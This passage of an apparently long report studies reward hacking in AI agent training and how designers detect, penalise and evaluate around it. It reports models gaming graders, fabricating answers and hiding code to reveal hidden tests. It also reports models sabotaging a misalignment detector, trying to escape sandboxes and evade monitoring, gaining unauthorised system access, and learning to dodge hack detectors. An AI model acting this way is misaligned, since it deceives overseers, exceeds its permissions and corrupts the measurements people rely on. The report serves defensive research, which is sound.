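It confirmed four cases, or about one rollout in a thousand, all on the same task. This is a minimum, because the team confirms a case only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Cases without that evidence stay open.

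The Accio Team concludes that, for a model of this size, hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and scoring rather than from strategic deception. The concentration of cases in one task supports this, although four cases is a small sample. The team also found tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Some required the agent to interpret images but gave it no working tool to do so. Agents then earned reward for making up plausible answers, which the team calls "false progress".

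Impossible tasks can do further damage when designers select training data. Designers often keep the tasks that the current model sometimes solves. If the model can pass an impossible task only by breaking the rules, an occasional pass makes the task look suitably difficult. Designers then keep it, and training reinforces the rule-breaking.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published a comparison of newer models in December 2026. Its 25 reward-hacking scenarios measure how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

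| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models with published weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had some of the highest rates, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Grok and Gemini, whose weights are not public, had even higher ones. Neither outlet describes the scenarios, so it is unclear how closely they resemble a training run with a progress reward. Still, the range of rates shows that the choice of starting model can matter a great deal.

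The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. Both found that more capable models generally do hack more often, though each found an exception in one developer's models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found the opposite. Rogero is more confident that the hacks have become more sophisticated.

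### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

An agent that games one reward may have learned a trick for one task or something broader. Anthropic tested this by training models to cheat and then observing them in other settings.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the first study, from November 2025. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. It pretended to follow safety rules and cooperated with imagined bad actors. When the researchers asked it to help code their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback improved its behaviour in chats but not in programming tasks.

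When the training prompt said that hacking was allowed, much less of the other misbehaviour appeared, and when it strictly forbade hacking, more appeared. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't come to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. Giving this permission, a technique called inoculation prompting, limits the spread of bad behaviour but doesn't make the agent any better at the task it is cheating on.

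*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the spread of misalignment from learning to hack and the benefit of inoculation prompting in a simple, openly available environment. Training in environments without the loopholes also reduced the misbehaviour. The researchers also trained a model on artificial documents to give it a belief that should have prevented the spread. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but learning to hack still made it more misaligned.

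Anthropic's second study, from August 2026, found a narrower effect. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* ("Anthropic strengthens safety measures after cases of 'deviation' by Claude, and also points to reward hacking") reports that the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which hacking had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its isolated environment, attack other systems, alter its own reward function and avoid safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved similarly.

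But this misbehaviour was largely confined to situations that involved a score. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model was no worse than the ordinary version on tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to misbehave on such tasks only by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. Rogero summarises work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grader rewarded. They found that o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded as training went on.

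Even the narrower effect is a problem for a designer who uses progress rewards. Every task in such a training run is graded, so an agent that has learned to game one metric may well try to game the next.

Both of Anthropic's studies made gaming much more common than it would be in a carefully run project. The first model received hints in advance, and the second trained on environments that the researchers had chosen for their flaws. A review also found problems in more than 10% of Anthropic's production environments, yet the released models didn't show the extreme behaviour in the same simulations. The studies therefore show what a large amount of gaming can cause, but not how much gaming is needed to cause it.

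The released models' good results offer only limited reassurance. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single cause and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. It suspects that updated training environments have since reduced the biased reasoning it found in these cases.

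### Repairing the metric and probing it before training

The best remedy is to fix the flaw in the scoring function so that the hack no longer earns reward. METR suggests using a detector to find hacks and then correcting the function, without punishing the model. The correction also works against attempts the detector missed, if they relied on the same flaw.

Repairing environments can take considerable work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during one training run. Some publicly available environments exposed answers or the names of hidden tests. In another, 982 tasks lacked a program they needed.

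Fixing a progress reward doesn't undo what the agent has already learned from it. When Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, it went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month to review them all. A fix also changes the measure, so a drop in the score may only mean that the new measure is stricter. To compare results from before and after, the designer has to score the same saved rollouts with both versions of the measure.

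Designers can find many flaws before training begins. One way is to run cheating attempts like TEV's fourteen, which must all score zero. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) automates the search with BenchJack, an agent that tries to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without performing the tasks. BenchJack works under the same conditions as an agent in a normal evaluation. If it succeeds, the undeserved score confirms that the suspected flaw is real.

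The designer learns less from an audit that finds nothing. The developers of the Avalon agents also audited their environments before training, but they describe the training run as the real test, and they made their 305 fixes during it. Training produces far more attempts than an audit does, and the agent's abilities change as it trains.

Developers should test a task's grading with honest solutions as well as attempts to cheat. The Accio Team accepts a task only if a reference solution shows that an agent can complete it with the permitted tools, and if deliberately bad results receive lower grades. The first check removes impossible tasks, on which agents could otherwise earn rewards by making up results.

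### Planting loopholes that a program can detect

Probing shows whether a loophole exists, but not whether a particular agent would use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures this by adding loopholes to text-based games. A loophole might be a solution left within the agent's reach, a flaw in the game's code, or access to the opponent's instructions. Because the researchers planted each loophole, a program can record with certainty when an agent uses it, and no person or language model has to interpret the rollout.

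They tested 12 models on 21 games, with five attempts at each game and three rounds per attempt. On average, the models used a loophole in 17.2% of attempts. The table shows the rates for five of the models.

| Model | Solution within reach | Flaw in the game's code | Opponent's instructions readable | Opponent's instructions editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
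| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

How often a model exploits one loophole does not reliably predict how often it will exploit another. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely exploited flaws in the code but often used its opponent's instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. A single overall rate, such as Gray Swan's, can hide differences of this size. A designer should therefore plant loopholes that resemble the likely flaws in the actual training environment.

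Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more often as the games got harder. This is a problem for progress rewards, which designers use mainly on tasks that agents can seldom finish. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. When agents played ten word games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the loophole, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A test with one short game per attempt would miss much of this behavior.

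In these games, an agent that uses a planted loophole can still win and collect the reward. That is fine for a test, but training on the same games would teach the agent to hack. It is safer to periodically test a copy of the agent on the games and keep the results out of training.

### Reading rollouts

Planted loopholes can reveal only the hacks the designer imagined. Finding others requires reading what the agent did, and reading rollouts at random is inefficient when hacks are rare. An auditor who read 300 of the Accio Team's 4,352 rollouts at random would have had about a 25% chance of seeing any of the four confirmed hacks.

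METR therefore screens rollouts first and has people read the ones that stand out. On tasks with an open-ended score, it looks for unusually high results. If it finds a hack, it reads every rollout of that type of task. This turns up many more cases, because many attempted hacks fail and leave the score low. Many other tasks are only passed or failed, so searching for high scores doesn't work, and METR has a language model flag suspicious rollouts instead. Both screens produce many false positives.

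METR compared the two screens on one set of rollouts. Both found the same two hacks, the language model found another two, and the search for high scores found one more, which makes five in total. If the screens miss cases independently of each other, the overlap gives a rough estimate of the true number:

estimated hacks = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = (3 × 4) / 2 = 6.

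That would mean one hack escaped both screens. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small, and it will be too low if both screens tend to miss the same subtle hacks. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms. According to Xataka, the company was then creating environments faster than it could check them, and alerts were piling up. Reviewing is also difficult when telling a clever solution from a hack takes expert knowledge. A designer who can't keep up with the alerts should probably add new environments more slowly.

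### Penalising detected hacks

A designer who has a detector may want to connect it to the reward, so that the agent loses points whenever the detector reports a hack. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1 and a detected one earns 0. The detector catches a share *m* of hacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest successes, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Hacking still pays if

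1 − *m* > *s* × (1 − *f*).

If a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest successes, a hack earns an average reward of 0.10. Honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time earn 0.32, so the agent does better by solving the task honestly. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, they earn 0.045, and hacking earns more than twice as much. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking both with and without a detector.

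The calculation assumes that *m* is constant, but training can lower it. If the agent shifts towards hacks that the detector tends to miss and *m* falls to 60%, a hack has an expected reward of 0.40, which is higher than that of an honest attempt even when honest attempts succeed 35% of the time.

Wong and colleagues observed this problem in a programming task, where they trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each condition. One detector was a much larger language model that judged the answers, and the other was a small network that read the trained model's internal activity. Most runs still ended in reward hacking with a simple penalty based on either detector. The models also did much worse at the honest task than models trained without the loophole.

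To find out why, they simulated detectors that were always correct except for random errors in 10% or 30% of cases. These worked at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The agent could learn nothing from random errors, whereas a real detector repeats the same kinds of errors. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty, just as Robometer's agreement with success before training was a poor guide to its value as a reward.

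Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but also taught the model to evade the detector more often. With more careful designs, Wong and colleagues reduced hacking in the medical chat task and a biography-writing task, in some cases to the level before training. Penalties can therefore help, although these experiments used one small model that didn't write out its reasoning. METR worries that in larger models, penalties could produce subtler hacks that look like good behaviour.

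When a hack detector is used as a penalty, it becomes a metric for both training and evaluation. The hacks it misses still earn full reward, so training makes them more common. A fall in detected hacks can mean that the agent hacks less or that it hides its hacks better. To tell which, the designer needs a second detector that makes different errors, or people who read a sample of rollouts. The designer must keep these additional verdicts out of the reward.

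## Keeping an evaluation valid after its metric has become a reward

A hack detector stops giving a reliable count of hacks once it feeds into the reward, and a progress metric used as a reward also loses some of its value as a measurement. A designer who needs a progress reward has to accept this loss for at least one metric, but can keep other measurements out of training and use them to evaluate the trained agent.

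### What the score still shows

Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for the share of its route it covers, and this training raises its average score from 0.3 to 0.9. The robot clearly does more of what earns reward. Low scores also remain informative after this training. A robot that stops after 100 metres has not delivered its parcel, so the designer can still use the metric to find the streets where it gets stuck.

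High scores become less reliable once a policy is trained on the metric. Training changes the mix of rollouts, as it did with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, so evaluators have to check again how many high-scoring rollouts end in a delivery. Comparisons between policies also become unfair. A robot trained on the metric may score 0.9 and a robot trained on deliveries 0.8, even if the second delivers more parcels.

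Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a score can drift from what it is meant to measure. They wanted a language model to write answers that people would prefer, but collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised the language model's answers against the smaller models' scores. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

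Some drift occurs even when the metric's only flaw is random error. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the expected true quality of a rollout that scores two points above average is only one point above average. But this kind of error can't make expected quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed needs another explanation, such as errors with a different distribution or answers that exploit the scorer.

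### Selecting with a test or training on it

A designer with a second test can either train several agents without it and keep one that passes, or add the test to the reward. AI alignment researchers have debated this choice for tests meant to reveal whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended.

A developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce a good system. A test passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 systems, 10 are good and 9 of those pass, while 9 of the 90 bad ones pass as well. If the developer keeps picking ideas at random and discards every system that fails, the first one to pass is good with probability

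9 / (9 + 9) = 50%.

Now suppose the developer penalises each system during training for failing the test. If a system can easily learn to pass without becoming good, nearly all 100 systems pass, including most of the 90 bad ones. The probability that a passing system is good is then little more than the original 10%.

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule if the candidates are random draws and the test had no influence on their training. The 10% figure is based on a guess that every bad system that fails is a small change away from a bad system that passes, and that training finds this small change before the larger one that would make the system good. That seems likely for a test that is easy to fool, but nobody can prove it from the set-up, because a penalty may alter the whole course of training.

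Selection also achieves much less if good systems are rarer and the test is weaker. If only 1% of candidates are good, and good ones are just twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being good. Adding tests helps if their errors are independent. In the original example, a system that passes two such tests has a 90% chance of being good.

Real candidates are also less independent than those in the example. Training ideas from one research team may all rest on the same mistake, and then a developer who keeps trying will eventually accept a bad system that passed by luck. So a long run of failures should lower the developer's estimate of how many candidates are good.

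Other participants in the debate reply that withholding a useful signal has a cost, since training on it may produce more good systems in the first place. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of good systems / pass rate of bad systems).

Training on the test pushes the ratio in brackets towards 1, but it may also raise the odds that a system is good before it is tested. If training raises the share of good systems from 10% to 60% and every system then passes, a passing system has a 60% chance of being good, compared with 50% under selection. If training raises the share only to 30%, selection is better. Selection also requires training more systems, because only 18% of those in the example pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

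For a progress metric, this reply is often convincing, because on long tasks an outcome-only reward may produce no successes for a test to select. Training on the metric can also teach a real skill along with any shortcuts, since a robot can't cover a kilometre of road without learning to drive. But these are reasons to train on one useful metric, and a designer with several can still keep the others out of training.

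### How far selection can move a policy

Selection still favours whatever the test overrates. For the simplest kind, in which the designer draws *n* samples and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a limit to how far the result can move from the original policy. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = average of log(new probability / original probability),

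where the average is over the rollouts that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that always does something the original did 2% of the time has moved at least log 50 = 3.9 nats.

Many papers give the divergence for the best of *n* samples as exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit:

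KL(best of *n*) ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

In their simplest example, a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of which is better. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, a change of log 2 (about 0.69 nats), however many samples the designer draws. The formula is nearly exact when every outcome is rare, as is usually the case for long rollouts.

The table gives this limit and the effect on a behaviour, such as reckless driving, that occurs in 2% of the original rollouts. If reckless rollouts always score highest, selection picks one whenever the sample of *n* rollouts contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^*n*.

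| Samples | Limit on the divergence | Reckless share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 8% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 28% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 87% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 100% |

Picking the best of 16 thus makes reckless driving 14 times as common but leaves most rollouts careful. Training on the same score or picking the best of 1,000 could make nearly every rollout reckless. The same calculation applies to choosing among trained policies, if each training run counts as one sample.

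Keeping the first candidate that passes a fixed threshold also limits the divergence. If a share *a* of candidates passes, the divergence is log(1/*a*), no matter how many candidates the developer rejects. In the example with the 18% pass rate, it is 1.7 nats, about the same as picking the best of 16.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed, a policy within *K* nats of the original can improve average quality by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. For the best of 16, this limit is 1.9 standard deviations. The actual gain is about 1.8 when the designer selects on quality itself, and smaller when the score contains errors.

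Reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further than selection does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when it was not penalised. They warn against using divergence to compare how hard two different methods optimise, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and a large change may be unrelated to the reward. At the same small-model score, training and selection looked much more alike, and training even reached a higher peak as scored by the large model. Selection is therefore milder mainly because it usually stops earlier.

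Selection can also go too far. For the best of *n*, Gao and colleagues found that quality follows

quality gained = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

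More training data makes a learned scorer safer to optimise, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues had a model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller models on its judgements. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of either *K* or the log of the number of comparisons, *M*, whichever was smaller. If *K* is not the limit and all comparisons are relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 25%. These experiments used single answers to prompts, so the numbers may differ for a model that scores an agent's progress over a long task.

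### Deciding what to hold back

The designer should choose the held-out evaluation before training starts. Someone who chooses it after seeing scores from several evaluations will be tempted to pick the one that makes the agent look best, and by then the most suitable metric may already be part of the reward.

The evaluation can differ from the reward in its tasks, its measure or its scoring code. Suppose a robot earns reward for the distance its satellite receiver records. The new scoring code measures the same distance using street cameras. For this robot, the table shows which of three faults each change would reveal.

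| Fault | Another town | Count of delivered parcels | Distance from street cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has memorised the training streets | Yes | No | No |
| It loses parcels at high kerbs | No | Yes | No |
| It circles under bridges, where a weak signal adds false distance | Only if the town has no such bridges | Yes, if the robot never arrives | Yes |

Testing on new tasks is usually the easiest change, and many projects make no other change. Examples include the work on *Sonic the Hedgehog* that used separate test levels and the driving planners trained on NAVSIM's score.

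A new measure reveals when an agent has become good at the wrong task. It often takes more effort to collect than the training metric. Training may need 100,000 rollouts, far too many to ask a customer about each parcel, but an evaluator can easily call 200 customers. So it makes sense to train on the easier metric, which gives frequent feedback, and keep the slow, accurate one for testing.

New scoring code, like TEV's separate progress scorer and final check, catches bugs and tricks that work only on one program, but not a misunderstanding of the task by a designer who wrote both programs.

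A new measure can also make much the same errors as the old one. Two language models that judge progress from the same screenshots and the same prompt will probably overrate many of the same rollouts. The designer can check this before training by having people grade a few hundred rollouts. If each judge overrates 10% of them and their errors are unrelated, both should overrate about 1%. If both overrate the same 8%, keeping one out of training gives little protection. The check can rule out a poor choice of judge, but passing it is no guarantee, because training may produce new behaviour that both judges overrate.

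### Reporting success, progress and cheating separately

A single reward curve is hard to interpret even when nobody is gaming it. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for a robot-training framework, therefore recommends the plain success rate as the truest measure of performance. The framework divides the reward it logs by rollout length, so if success earns a reward of 1, a robot that succeeds after 50 steps is logged at 0.02 and one that succeeds after 200 steps at 0.005.

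When agents are trained on a progress reward, every report should give the success rate alongside the progress score, with the number of rollouts used to calculate the success rate. It should also give a separate figure for confirmed cheating, because how an evaluator counts cheating can determine the result.

This happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions.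 In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
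| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If an agent solves three long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four, counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%. This may underrate the agent, since it might have solved some of those four tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives 70%, but credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the four attempts gives 50%, but discarding left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three rules.

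METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. These other measures therefore made a judgement possible, although the scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

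METR does not report that OpenAI trained the model on these tasks. Keeping tasks out of training therefore doesn't protect an evaluation if the agent tends to look for ways around the scoring across tasks.

A held-out signal is most useful when it can still reveal problems. METR values one such signal, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. It adds that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

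Some groups now measure cheating directly. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The test puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. If a model has a high rate, someone should read the rollouts behind its other scores, though the rate alone doesn't show that those scores are false.

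### Limiting how often anyone consults the test

Each time a developer changes the agent in response to the held-out score, the test influences the next version. Developers usually study what failed and try something similar to what worked, instead of picking candidates at random as in the example with the 10% of good systems. In doing so, they slowly train the agent on the test.

Even just picking the agent version with the highest test score inflates that score. Suppose 16 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer runs each on 100 held-out tasks. If the chance variation in their scores is independent, the highest score will be about 59% on average. On 100 fresh tasks, the version that earned it will average 50%. With 1,000 held-out tasks, the highest score would average about 53%, so larger tests can be reused more.

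A team can keep two held-out sets, using the first for everyday decisions and the second only for the final version or at a few points fixed in advance. The report should state how many versions the team scored on each set. If the final version fails on the second set and the team changes the agent in response, that set becomes another everyday set, and the next final version needs a new test.

### Retiring a test that has leaked

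SWE-bench Verified shows how even a carefully prepared test can become less useful over time. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 programming problems and kept 500. Each problem comes from a real software project. The agent receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its own repair passes tests it can't see.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why, in February, the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised others to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required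 a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed. In another, the tests checked all three faults fixed by the original repair, but the description covered only one.

If all 82 problems were impossible to solve honestly, an honest agent could score at most 83.6%. The best score was already close to that limit, so further gains might reflect memory more than skill.

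OpenAI also found direct evidence of memorization. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced details of the original fix or the task description for some problems, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the project's release notes.

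The ordinary training text for these models contained the benchmark's answers, which was enough to spoil the benchmark even without a reward based on it. The faulty tests made this worse, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests whose requirements a competent programmer couldn't guess. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in discrediting the benchmark, because leaked problems can make rival models look better. But OpenAI's examples include its own model, and anyone can compare the quoted repairs with the public originals.

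A designer can check for such leaks by adding a few tasks that nobody could solve from the instructions alone. An agent that solves one has either seen the answer or found a way around the scoring. These tasks should be kept out of training, because training on them would reward that behaviour.

Switching to another public benchmark did not solve OpenAI's problem for long. The company had recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some faults make tasks too hard and others too easy. Engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. An agent rewarded for passing such tests would learn to leave repairs incomplete.

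OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although this takes far more work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR has extended its test with longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. This may be because developers can train most easily on work that a program can check, but open-ended tasks may also simply be harder.

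Records of real work can provide another comparison. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks with automatic scoring greatly overstate how long a task agents can complete in practice. Such records are hard to compare with a benchmark because the tasks differ and the company chooses what to publish.

New tests will also still require human effort for now. In one of its open-ended tasks, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful.
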